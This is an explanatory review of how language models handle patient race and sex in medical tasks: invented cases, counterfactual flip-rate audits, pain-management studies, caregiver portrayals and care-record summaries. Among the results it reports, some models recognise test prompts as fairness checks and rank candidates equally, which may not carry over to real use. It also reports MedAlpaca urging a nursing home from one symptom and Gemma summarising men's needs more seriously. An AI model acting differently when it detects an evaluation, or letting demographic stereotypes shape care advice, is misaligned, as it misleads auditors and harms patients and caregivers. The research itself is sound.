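### Guessing the sex of a patient

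In the Oxford study by Tsintsiper and colleagues, the models were given an existing case and had to supply only the patient's sex. Besides the extreme results for psychiatry, rheumatology and urology, all four models labelled every haematology patient female and every cardiology patient male. (The paper's discussion section wrongly lists cardiology among the specialties labelled female.) Three of the models labelled 95% to 100% of lung patients male, while Claude labelled 55% male. Changing the models' temperature setting made no overall difference.

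These percentages are based on very few cases. The 50 vignettes covered 44 specialties, so most specialties had only one, and ten identical answers to that vignette produced a result of 100%. Such a result is weak evidence of how a model treats a whole specialty, such as cardiology.

An even split may also not be the right baseline. A condition can call for the same first tests in both sexes and still be more common in one. In Liu's national data, men make up 42.4% of people with hypertension and 57.8% of people with hepatitis B, so an even split would have too many men for the first disease and too few for the second. Forcing a one-word answer exaggerates the problem, because if 60% of patients with certain symptoms are women, the best guess for every patient is "female".

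### Null results and newer models

*Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* (2024) reports no over-representation of Black or Hispanic patients in cancer cases written by three chatbots. Similarly, the share of Black patients in GPT-4's colon cancer cases was close to the real share. Models seem to over-represent Black patients mainly in diseases that medical writing already associates with them, so a study's choice of diseases can determine whether it finds over-representation.

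Results from the same named product can also change over time. *Through a Glass Darkly* (2025) tested ChatGPT in March 2024 and again in May by asking it to invent patients with five inherited conditions, each historically associated with particular ethnic groups. The share of patients from the associated groups fell from 75% to 50% for sickle cell anaemia and from 100% to 70% for cystic fibrosis, but rose from 90% to 100% for an enzyme deficiency that affects how the body handles alcohol. The overall change was statistically significant (P = 0.027), but none of the individual changes was.

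Such shifts are a good reason not to apply these percentages to current models. Developers released o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Zouakia and colleagues reviewed 72 studies, 40 of which used models from the GPT-4 family. Their search ended on 10 May 2026, so the review covers no models released after that date.

### Which population to compare with

Veenhuizen and O’Malley used the whole population as their benchmark, while Zack, Docking and Liu used people with the disease. A further option is people who actually seek care. HIV in the United States shows how much the choice can change the verdict. About 12% of residents are Black, as are 40% of people with HIV. To add a figure for clinics, suppose that 65% of Black people with HIV attend one regularly, and 80% of everyone else with HIV. Black patients would then make up

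$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.65}{0.40 \times 0.65 + 0.60 \times 0.80} \approx 35\%$$

of those in the waiting room. Now take a model that makes 35% of its HIV patients Black.

| Benchmark | Black share | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 12% | 23 points too high |
| People with HIV | 40% | 5 points too low |
| People with HIV who attend clinics (supposed) | 35% | Exact match |

The model would fail Docking's 20-point test under the first benchmark because it includes too many Black patients. It includes slightly too few under the second. It matches the third exactly, but only because it reproduces the effect of the barriers that keep some people out of clinics.

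When a prompt names a disease, the whole population is hard to defend as a benchmark, because a model that correctly reflects who gets the disease would be marked wrong. The benchmark makes more sense when the prompt names no disease, as in the British study, but it is still only approximate. Older people see doctors more often than younger adults do, so the lack of anyone over 56 would look even worse in a comparison with real patients.

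The patients who come in for care are the natural standard for cases that test a symptom checker or a triage tool, because they are the people who will use it. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (2026) describes a way to build cases from attendance records. It also notes that researchers rarely check how well a set of vignettes matches a population, even when the vignettes come from real patients.

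### Whether teaching cases should match real patients

A teacher may have good reason to want a mix of patients that differs from the real one. Suppose each student studies three cases of multiple sclerosis. About 76% of real patients are women, so if the cases match reality, 44% of students will see only women. If GPT-4 writes the cases, 96% of the patients will be women, and the share of students who see only women rises to 88%. If the teacher makes half the patients men, that share falls to about 13%. Far more students will then have studied a man with the disease before they have to treat one.

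The argument is even stronger when a disease looks different from one patient to another. Veenhuizen and O'Malley cite a pilot study in which illustrations showing a wider range of people improved recognition of skin conditions on dark skin, and earlier work in which only 1% of psoriasis images from the image generator DALL·E 3 showed darker skin. A faithful sample has a similar weakness with emergencies. The triage paper points out that random sampling can leave out uncommon but critical conditions while supplying many near-identical common ones.

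Stereotyped cases can also teach students to rely on a patient's identity when they should ask about behaviour. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a preprint in which a model played patients discussing medication to prevent HIV. The summary does not name the model. Across 4,320 conversations, anal sex featured in all of the gay men's cases, 83% of the bisexual men's and 3% of the heterosexual men's. A trainee who practised on these patients would have little reason to ask a heterosexual man about it, and could miss someone who needed the medication. Checking finished conversations would not catch every such bias, because the model gave women higher alcohol use when it wrote the case scripts and lower use when it acted them out, and the two errors cancelled out.

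The main objection to changing the demographic mix of invented patients is that prevalence is itself medical knowledge. Docking and colleagues call it an important component of diagnostic reasoning, and a student who sees equal numbers of men and women with a disease that mostly affects women may learn the wrong odds. A vague instruction to be fair can also make the mix worse. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid bias, it over-represented women and Black patients across all the diseases, whatever their real prevalence. Telling it to consider prevalence had little effect.

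The objection is fairly weak for a handful of cases, because no student could work out from three patients that 76% of people with multiple sclerosis are women, and a teacher can simply state the figure. It is stronger for a bank of several hundred cases, from which students could learn roughly how common a disease is in each group. A teacher who changes the mix in such a bank should choose the proportions deliberately and tell students the real ones.

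## How identity effects are tested and told apart from noise

The counterfactual test is meant to show whether a model treats two people with the same illness differently, since counting invented patients shows only who appears in the model's text. It builds on a formal definition of fairness that is stricter than the tests people run in practice.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision about a person fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Take a person whose protected characteristic, such as race, has the value $a$ and whose record otherwise reads $x$. Write $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ for the output that the model would give if the characteristic were set to $a'$ and all the consequences followed. The model is counterfactually fair if

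$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every output $y$ and every alternative group $a'$. Both sides of the equation concern the same individual, so the definition does not compare two people who happen to have similar records.

Calculating the right-hand side requires a causal model. An analyst uses the person's record to estimate the unobserved background causes, changes the characteristic, and recalculates everything it influences. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Suppose people of one race also tend to prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Changing a driver's race would change the likely colour of the car and therefore the price, so pricing by colour alone is unfair even though the insurer never looks at race.

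Nobody has a causal model like that for patients. If a Black woman with chest pain had been a White man, her job, neighbourhood, past treatment and perhaps her heart disease might have been different too. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone applying the definition must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider.

The counterfactual test avoids that choice by changing only the words that identify the patient. As Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Instability Floors*, it therefore measures how a model responds to text, not what would have happened to the person had their identity been different. A model could pass the test and still treat groups unequally in a real hospital by relying on postcodes or the tone of earlier notes.

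### Flip rates and the noise floor

Most counterfactual tests report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes when the identity changes. For a yes-or-no answer $\phi$, a set of vignettes $V$, a reference identity $c_0$ and another identity $c$,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \mathbb{1}\left[\phi(v, c_0) \neq \phi(v, c)\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. The noise floor is the same calculation with the identical prompt run twice. If a model recommends a scan with probability $p$ on every run, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$.

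Suppose researchers give a model 200 cases, each written once about a man and once about a woman, and ask whether to order a scan. The answer changes in 20 cases, a flip rate of 10%. When the researchers rerun the prompts about men without changing anything, 18 answers change, so the noise floor is 9%. Changing the patient's sex produced only two more flips than rerunning the same prompts. A count of this size typically varies by about four through chance alone, so the 10% flip rate is not evidence of bias.

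A flip rate is not evidence of fairness either, because it ignores the direction of the changes. If the woman gained a scan in ten of the 20 cases that changed and lost one in the other ten, the changes cancel out. If she lost it in 17 and gained it in three, the flip rate is still 10%, but women get scans 7 percentage points less often, and chance would produce a split that lopsided only about three times in 1,000. McNemar's test would detect this difference because it uses only the pairs that disagree and tests whether they lean one way.

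Bellibatlu and colleagues work out how little a real effect adds to a flip rate. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of a yes under the two identities, and $f_0$ and $f_1$ the corresponding noise floors, the expected flip rate for a case is

$$p_0(1-p_1) + p_1(1-p_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_0 + f_1) + (p_1 - p_0)^2$$

If changing the patient's identity doubles the chance of an opioid from 10% to 20%, two runs with the same identity will disagree 18% of the time for the first identity and 32% for the second. These noise floors average 25%. Two runs with different identities will disagree 26% of the time, so doubling the chance of an opioid puts the flip rate only one percentage point above the average floor. Researchers who measured only one floor could overestimate the effect or miss it, since 26% is well above 18% and well below 32%. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring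 the floor under both identities and testing the direction of the changes separately.

### How large the floor is

The same team built FairMedAgent, software that takes a model through a case in stages, and released it in September 2026. The model sets the urgency, orders tests, receives fixed results, decides on admission and intensive care, prescribes, and plans the follow-up. To measure the noise floor, the team ran 16 invented cases ten times each without changing anything and scored six yes-or-no decisions in each run. Ten runs make 45 pairs per case, which gave 4,320 comparisons across all cases and decisions. The main model's decisions differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%. The service identified that model as Claude Haiku 4.5.

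The disagreement rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so some of that disagreement may reflect a vague question. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, all ten runs gave the same answer.

| Model | Noise floor |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 6.7% |
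| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% |

A flip rate of 10% would be four times Qwen3's noise floor but less than half of Phi-3 Mini's. These are the two smallest models whose size is public, so size does not predict the noise floor. Differences in the models' default settings, which were used for each run, explain part of the variation between models.

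Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model always pick the most likely word, removed the disagreement in three of the four models that the team ran on its own computer. Another model, run on a commercial service, still gave answers that disagreed 2.3% of the time, probably because such services process requests in groups, which slightly alters the arithmetic. If a hospital will use the model at a higher temperature, testing at 0 is also a poor substitute for testing at that temperature. At 0, a change in an answer's probability from 20% to 45% has no effect on the output, even though a much smaller change from 49% to 51% flips it.

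Even if a model always gives the same answer to a repeated prompt, it may change its answer because a demographic label was added, whichever group the label names. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, seven of which gave identical answers every time the team repeated a prompt. One of the seven, GPT-OSS-120B, changed its urgency rating in 53% of cases when the team added a demographic label to a case that had none. For another of the seven, Qwen2.5 7B, adding "White" changed 15.9% of ratings and adding "Non-Hispanic Black" changed 19.0%. Much of the effect seems to come from adding any label, so a test of racial bias should compare one label with another. FairMedAgent also includes an irrelevant attribute as a control, to measure how much a model reacts to extra words.

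### The pain audit

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used most of these precautions in one audit. They chose pain because doctors treat it unequally, and models could copy that disparity. Their first study gave six cases to four open-weight models, which anyone can download. The second tested 17 models, some at more than one setting for how much they reason before answering, which made 24 configurations in total. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Seventeen of the configurations also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, a collection that a clinician wrote to test for bias in pain treatment.

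Every case came in eight versions, covering men and women who were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. In one condition the prompt stated the identity, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman". In the other it gave only a name, such as Lakisha Washington, although pronouns in the Q-Pain cases still revealed the patient's sex. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10. They also chose a class of painkiller or, for Q-Pain, whether to offer an opioid and at which of two doses. Young and Matthews compared each answer with the one for a White man in the same case. Where the service allowed it, both prompts used the same seed, the number that sets the software's random choices.

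In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain score, and the models repeated that score in 61% to 100% of answers. A copied score can't reveal bias, so Young and Matthews replaced the scores in the cases with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room and grimacing.

The two studies produced 58,080 responses, and the second included 1,386 comparisons between a demographic group and White men. None of these comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Changing the identity altered answers a median of only half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt with a new seed.

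The correction matters because a test with no real effect behind it still has about a one in 20 chance of a p-value below 0.05. Among 1,386 independent tests, about 69 would pass that threshold by luck. In the audit 25 did, although the two numbers are not directly comparable, because all the comparisons for a model share the same answers about White men. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Young and Matthews used, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for one that satisfies

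$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{1386} \times 0.05$$

where $k$ is its rank. If only one result is real, its p-value has to be below about 0.00004.

Six differences survived a narrower correction, which covered only the seven comparisons for one configuration, cue and outcome. All six favoured Black patients. The models rated their pain 0.15 to 0.17 points higher than a White man's, or offered them an opioid about 10 percentage points more often. Someone auditing only DeepSeek would have reported a finding that an audit of the whole panel would not support. The total of 1,386 comparisons also overstates how much the study could detect, because 672 of them used the six-case set. With six cases the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, so those comparisons had practically no chance of surviving correction.

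### Showing that a difference is small

A test may find no difference only because it has too little data. Equivalence testing instead requires evidence that the difference is small. Researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and declare two groups equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

Young and Matthews set the margin for pain ratings at one point, half the change that matters to patients with chronic pain. All 574 differences fell within it. They call that margin generous, and they added the analysis after their first draft, but a much tighter margin gives nearly the same result. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. This is good evidence that race and sex hardly affect pain ratings in this task.

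The evidence on opioids is weaker. In the first study, the confidence intervals for strong opioids ran from 25 points below the rate for White men to 20 points above it, so a gap of about 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed. With the Q-Pain cases, 229 of 238 comparisons of how often models offered an opioid showed equivalence within 10 points, but only 170 did within 5 points. For the high dose, only 118 showed equivalence within 5 points. The audit therefore often cannot rule out a 5-point gap in pain relief, which would matter in a hospital.

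The choice of model had far larger effects than the patient's identity. The table shows the largest differences on the Q-Pain cases.

| What changed | Pain rating | Share given the high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's race or sex | 0.17 points | 10 percentage points |
| Amount of reasoning, same model | 0.38 points | 19 percentage points |
| System running the same Gemma 3 model | 0.02 points | 25 percentage points |
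| Model or configuration | 0.79 points | 87 percentage points |

For the same White man, Gemma 3 recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 in 93%. Two copies of Gemma 3 also recommended different doses, but they differed in numerical precision, software and prompt format, so it is unclear which of these changed the dose. A hospital that tests one version of a model therefore cannot assume the result holds for another.

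The clinician's reference answer to all 50 Q-Pain cases in the audit is an opioid at the low dose, so the audit can't test whether models withhold opioids correctly, or do so more readily for some patients. Nine of the 17 configurations offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, which suggests that many cases were too clear-cut for identity to affect the decision. The models also gave short, fixed-format answers to a single prompt, whereas a real record might contain years of notes. Young and Matthews wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first study's results, and the proprietary models they tested were not the strongest their makers offered.

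### Label, name or dialect

Researchers can signal a patient's identity to a model in several ways, and the choice of cue can reverse a study's conclusion. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four cues in 14.8 million prompts: an explicit label, a first name, dialect, and a record of earlier conversations. The prompts asked three models for advice on health, pay or the law, such as whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss.

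In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three topics, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured, and the same was true of sex. If the direction supported by most cues is taken as correct, a study that used a single cue would have been wrong about race 32% of the time and about sex 23% of the time.

Models often miss subtler cues to race, such as names and dialect. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users in 99% of prompts that included a racial label, but in only 9% to 36% of prompts with names, depending on the list of names, and 10% of prompts with dialect. If a study that relies on names finds no racial difference, the model may have treated patients equally or may not have inferred their race.

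Dialect raises a different problem because it changes the wording of the request. Tonneau and colleagues had a model rewrite prompts in African American Vernacular English and compared the answers with those to the standard English versions. OLMo 2 never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers shifted more with dialect than those of any other model tested. It may have been responding to grammar rather than race, but that distinction would matter little to a Black patient who got worse advice because they wrote in the dialect.

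Evidence is mixed for the theory that models suppress bias when a prompt states someone's race, so that only indirect cues reveal it. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found stronger bias with highly explicit cues than with implicit ones. In the pain audit, stated labels shifted ratings slightly more than names did, but towards higher pain ratings for Black patients. This fits the idea that post-training teaches models to respond more cautiously to such labels, though Young and Matthews did not test that explanation.

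Names also carry information about age, class and region, so one name cannot represent a whole group. In the first pain study, Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than a White man's. Young and Matthews had used two names for each group, and the other patients' ratings averaged 0.13 points above Greg Baker's but only 0.01 above Todd Walsh's. If they had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against White men that was specific to one name. These gaps are tiny and Young and Matthews did not test them formally, but published effects can be small too.

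Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used 40 names to test five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. To check that they could have found a bias, they planted artificial ones in the triage rankings. Their analysis recovered a planted gap of half a position almost exactly, but it could not distinguish gaps of a tenth of a position or less from zero. Being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 positions, as much as any demographic effect they measured.

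Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models candidates who were identical except for their names, and the models ranked them equal in every comparison. When later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The equal rankings are weak evidence of how the models would behave in a hospital, where no two patients have identical records. For the main ranking test, Vohra and Ravikiran therefore varied the candidates' quality as well, and the models then rarely mentioned fairness.

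### What the systematic reviews count

In their 2025 systematic review, Omar and colleagues counted 22 of 24 studies as finding bias, but the review's table supports a lower number. Four of its 24 rows list no significant bias or only minimal bias: those on emotion recognition, text about patients with different racial labels, diagnostic accuracy and translation. The table also includes much non-clinical or dated work, such as studies of recommendation letters, student advising and legal text, and several of BERT and GPT-3. The search ended in July 2024. Seven of the studies did not clearly deal with confounding factors, which are other differences that could explain a result.

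Publication bias, which the review warns of, could inflate the figure further. Suppose 70 of every 100 audits find bias, and all 70 are published but only 6 of the other 30 are. Then 70 of 76 published audits, or 92%, report bias, the same percentage as 22 out of 24. Nobody knows the real rates, so the example shows only that such a high figure is compatible with many unpublished null results.

Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications*, reviewed 38 studies and called the bias "pervasive and systemic", while citing four that found no significant bias. Their definition of bias is broad enough to include differences between models as well as between patients. One of their main examples of bias arising from a model's design is that Gemini recommended strong opioids more often than GPT-4 did. According to Young and Matthews,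 who describe what seems to be the same study, the patient's race and sex had no effect on either model's recommendations.

### Pervasive bias, or noise and old models

Researchers who call the bias pervasive can point to studies that report it in diagnosis, treatment and written text, for race, sex, income and insurance, and in several countries. Liu and colleagues, for instance, found that Qwen suggested women had less need for pain medication. Noise cannot explain every result. Most of the models that Aljohani and colleagues tested gave the same answer each time they received the same prompt, and some of these still gave different ratings when the demographic label changed. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of emergency triage, cites earlier research suggesting that models' bias is more often covert than overt. If so, tests that state the patient's race and accept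 only a one-word answer could easily miss it.

Sceptics of demographic bias have a strong case on pain. Q-Pain found significant differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3, but Young and Matthews gave the same cases to much newer models and found no disadvantage for minority or female patients. The comparison shows that findings from 2021 are a poor guide to current models, though it does not prove that newer training removed the bias, because the methods differ. Many earlier audits also never measured a noise floor, which makes their flip rates hard to interpret.

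This disagreement arises partly because studies test different tasks. The null results come mainly from short, structured decisions where only a name or label differs. In those decisions, the sceptics' position is well supported for pain ratings, but less so for opioids. It has much less support for dialect, insurance or housing, and for long free text, which few audits with a measured noise floor have covered.

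The argument about noise does not apply to the invented patients either, though those findings may be out of date. Zack and colleagues' sarcoidosis figures, for example, came from 1,000 runs. Random variation could have changed the number of Black patients by a dozen or so, but it could not have produced the skew.

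## How models describe caregivers and the people they care for

Most American caregivers are women, and the person they look after is most often a parent. In *Prevalence and predictors of artificial intelligence chatbots use for caregiving*, Monin, Angrisani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,300 caregivers from a panel built to represent American adults, between August and October 2025. All of them helped someone with everyday activities such as dressing, taking medicine or paying bills, and looking after a healthy young child did not count.

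Women made up 68% of the caregivers in the sample. About 57% of the caregivers were White, 16% Hispanic and 13% Black. 17% were under 40, and 17% were 70 or over. About 44% cared for a parent, 20% for a spouse or partner, 12% for a son or daughter, and 24% for someone else. A quarter had household incomes below $30,000.

Of the 1,300 caregivers, 487 had used an AI chatbot, and roughly 120 (about 9% of all the caregivers) had used one to help with caregiving. Among those 120, 58% wanted information and 34% wanted emotional support. Compared with other chatbot users, they tended to score lower on tests of reasoning and vocabulary, know less about the internet, and feel less sure of themselves as caregivers. They may find it harder to notice when an answer is based on a wrong assumption about them.

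### The caregivers in generated text

The survey's figures for real caregivers can be compared with the caregivers that models invent. If a model had learned that 68% of caregivers are women, then exaggerated the imbalance by squaring each sex's share and rescaling the results to total 100%, about 82% of its caregivers would be women. To check, researchers could request 1,000 cases that include a caregiver and record the caregiver's sex, age, race and relationship to the patient, as Zack and colleagues did for patients.

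Putland, Chikodzore-Paterson and Brookes (2025), in *We No Longer Recognized Her as a Human Being*, come close to such a count, but they studied only 52 texts and don't report the share of caregivers who are women. In October 2023, they used Sudowrite, a writing tool for novelists that runs on several language models, to generate 13 texts from each of four prompts: "I am a man with dementia", "I saw a man with dementia", and the same two sentences about a woman.

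The texts do not state the sex of some caregivers. Where they do, the relatives who give practical care are all wives or daughters. One wife feeds her husband with a spoon, and one daughter rubs lotion into her mother's hands. The texts never mention a job for any woman, whether she has dementia or cares for someone who does, but one man with dementia pictures himself as a successful businessman.

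This pattern partly reflects reality, since women make up about two-thirds of unpaid dementia caregivers in the United Kingdom. If the texts gave the sex of only five caregivers, a model that matched the real share would still make all five women 13% of the time, but with ten caregivers, all would be women only 2% of the time. Half the prompts were about men, whose spouses are usually women, so the lack of husbands caring for their wives is stronger evidence of bias than the presence of wives caring for their husbands.

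A social worker influenced by this stereotype may expect a daughter to step in and so record less need for paid help, and may not think to ask whether a husband or son is struggling. Putland and colleagues analysed only the texts, so their study provides no evidence of either effect.

### The people receiving care

Sudowrite's descriptions of people with dementia were bleak. Of the 52 texts, 32 mentioned old age or frailty, 24 mentioned death or decay, 23 described a loss of bodily control, and 19 suggested that the person's self had gone. Young people with dementia barely featured, although about 9% of real cases begin before age 65. Dementia shaped the characters far more than their sex did, but the texts likened women to children 12 times and men 7 times, and only men carried weapons.

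The tool explains some of this, because Putland and colleagues used a Sudowrite function that describes a subject through sight, sound, touch, taste, smell and metaphor, which invites images of the body. They also generated no texts about people without dementia, so it is unclear how much grimmer the dementia texts were than Sudowrite's usual output. An assessor who absorbed the idea that a person with dementia is no longer really there might stop asking what that person wants and recommend residential care sooner, though the study did not test this.

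*Encoding Inequity* (Korpan, 2025) examined how a description of care changes with the person receiving it. Korpan told GPT-4o that it was a caregiving robot for, for example, a "Bangladeshi person" or a "person with dementia", and asked for its characteristics, its duties and a typical scene. The experiment used 138 such labels, plus one prompt with no label. Because the caregiver was a robot, the results don't show how models portray relatives who give care.

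| Type of label | Words | Words per sentence | Positive tone | Similarity to the unlabelled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 750 | 16.7 | 0.153 | 0.257 |
| Disability | 732 | 16.8 | 0.125 | 0.215 |
| Gender, sex and sexuality | 715 | 18.6 | 0.145 | 0.196 |
| Race, ethnicity and nationality | 723 | 18.9 | 0.153 | 0.160 |

The last column shows how similar each answer's vocabulary was to that of the unlabelled answer, with 1 meaning identical. Answers about age groups were the most similar, and those about racial and national groups were the least. When Korpan grouped the answers by vocabulary, the unlabelled one was placed with those about older and disabled people. GPT-4o's default recipient of care therefore seems to be old or disabled, which is reasonable.

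Korpan reads the shorter sentences about age and disability as possibly paternalistic, but a difference of two words per sentence is weak evidence for that. The less positive tone for disability is also ambiguous, because software that scores tone gives lower scores to passages about pain or falls, even respectful ones. GPT-4o answered each prompt only once, so the baseline is a single text that might have been different on another run.

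GPT-4o described the robot's duties in fewer words for labels of race, gender and sexuality than for labels of age. This is the finding closest to an assessment of need, and a shorter description could mean less help. But people of different ages need different amounts of care, and Korpan did not test whether a robot given these descriptions would do less for anyone.

### Children's weight and their parents

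People readily blame parents, particularly when a child is overweight. *Same child, different risk* tested how seven models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3, explain childhood obesity. The researchers typed their questions into the models' public websites, as a parent would, and repeated each one three times.

Six of the questions described a 10-year-old without giving the child's sex, race or background. Two paediatricians, who did not know which model wrote each answer, checked all 126 answers for stigmatising language, including moralising, insulting terms for weight, stereotypes about race or income, and calling the child "he" by default. They found none. This is solid evidence that open insults are rare, although with 126 answers the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

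The scoring had no separate item for blaming parents. The closest item was whether an answer mentioned any cause outside the individual's behaviour, such as the price of food, unsafe streets or parents' working hours. Only 20 of the 126 answers did. Qwen mentioned such causes most often, in 39% of its answers, and GLM never did. Parents largely control a 10-year-old's meals, screen time and bedtime, so an answer that covers only those things implies that the parents caused the obesity, even if it is worded politely. This is an inference from the scores, and nobody measured how parents reacted to the answers.

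The other questions described two children who differed in one respect and asked which was more likely to become obese. When both children had the same risk factor, such as too little sleep, the models picked the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 combinations of model and topic. Childhood obesity is linked to income, so these answers may be accurate for populations. But all other conditions in the prompt were equal, which rules out many of the reasons for the link.

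Answers comparing rural and urban children were much less stable. Western models tended to pick the rural child and Chinese models the urban one, though every prompt was in English. Adding the same risk factor to both children changed the answer in 22 of 42 cases. A shared risk factor gives little reason to change the answer, and with three runs per question, some of the changes are probably ordinary variation between runs.

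A school nurse who read that poorer children are at higher risk might check on a poorer child sooner, which would help. The nurse might also look for faults in the child's home and miss the same problem in a richer child. The study examined only the models' answers, so it did not measure either effect.

### What models assume when caregivers ask for help

A model may also respond differently to caregivers than to professionals. In *InvisibleBench*, Madad (2025) cites research that used CoRUS, a method for simulating questions from people in different roles. According to Madad, models used 17% more supportive language and gave 19% less specific knowledge when the question seemed to come from a patient or caregiver rather than a practitioner.

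Caregivers who have to give injections or spot a drug reaction need detail, though less of it is sometimes kinder and clearer in other situations. Those in the American survey helped with an average of six tasks from a list of ten that included managing medicines and using medical equipment. A caregiver who doesn't know which symptoms matter may also leave them out when a nurse asks how things are going, making the patient's need look smaller than it is. Madad argues that the imbalance leaves caregivers comforted but without guidance they can act on. The two percentages describe only the answers, so they don't establish whether this happens.

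Two recent tests check for wrong assumptions about caregivers. The first, *RubRIX* (Goel, Lee and colleagues, 2026), has 29 yes-or-no questions for assessing a model's reply to a caregiver. One asks whether the reply shows gender bias, for instance by assuming the caregiver is a woman or telling her what she should do "as a wife/daughter". Others ask whether the reply blames the caregiver, ignores how different cultures organise care, or describes people with dementia as if they were children.

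Based on the American survey, about 30% of caregivers are daughters looking after a parent, assuming women are as common among people caring for a parent as among other caregivers. A model that always described the caregiver as a daughter would be wrong about seven times in ten.

Goel and colleagues ran six models on more than 20,000 posts from online caregiver forums and used GPT-5-nano to judge the replies. On the dementia forum, the average reply had between 1.3 and 3.1 of the 29 problems the judge checked for, depending on the model. Those averages combine bias with factual errors, overconfidence and missed signs of distress, so they don't measure how often a model assumed the caregiver was a woman. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 133 of 150 replies, but they assessed its verdict on each reply as a whole, so their agreement is only weak evidence of its accuracy on any single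 question.

One published reply shows how quickly a description can lead to a decision about care. A caregiver wrote that their mother, who had dementia, kept trying to "go home". MedAlpaca, a small medical model, replied that the mother was "not in her right mind" and needed to be in a nursing home. It recommended the most intensive form of care based on one common symptom. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not track what caregivers did with such advice.

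InvisibleBench tests longer conversations, from three turns to more than 20, and checks for assumptions about money. Madad gives the example of Maria, who looks after her mother on a household income of $35,000 and whose chatbot suggests hiring help at $30 an hour. Ten hours a week would cost $15,600 a year, or 45% of that income. A caseworker who later read that Maria had been offered ideas for respite and used none of them might think she was coping. The benchmark does not test for this, because it scores only what the chatbot writes.

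Madad tested four models in 2025. On the "belonging" part of the test, DeepSeek Chat v3 scored 92%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 80%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 76% and GPT-4o Mini 64%. These scores are tentative because each model faced only 17 scripted scenarios, a single model did the judging, and Madad, who works for the caregiving company GiveCare, had not yet compared the judging model's verdicts with those of human experts. The scores also reflect warmth and practical advice, not only assumptions about class or culture.

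### Summaries of care records

Care managers often have no time to read a record that goes back decades, so a summary may be all they see before deciding how urgent a case is. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested such summaries using social workers' descriptions, written between 2010 and 2020, of the needs of 617 older people in one London borough.

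Rickman used a counterfactual test. Llama 3 first corrected the spelling in each record and then produced a copy in which only the person's sex was changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman left out records in which sex affected the facts, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence, and discarded any pair whose sentences no longer had the same number of words. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 3,702 summaries per model for each sex.

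Llama 3 showed no significant differences in tone, topics or individual words between its descriptions of men and women. Google's Gemma, a model of similar size released in the same year, showed many.

| Terms in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health (all terms) | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health (all terms) | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
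| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Rickman identifies two ways that summaries of the same record can differ. One is inclusion bias, in which the model selects different facts. Gemma wrote that one man was hospitalised after a fall and treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". In the matching summary, the woman had a fall and "subsequent health complications". In another pair, the man's summary mentioned a serious fall and a broken bone in his neck, while the woman's referred only to her current situation and healthcare needs.

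Wording bias (Rickman calls it linguistic bias) means a model reports the same fact in different words for different demographic groups. Gemma described a man with dementia as "unable to meet his needs at home" and an otherwise identical woman as someone who "requires assistance with daily living activities". It described men as having a "complex medical history" but women as having only a "medical history". It was also more likely to describe women as managing "despite" their conditions.

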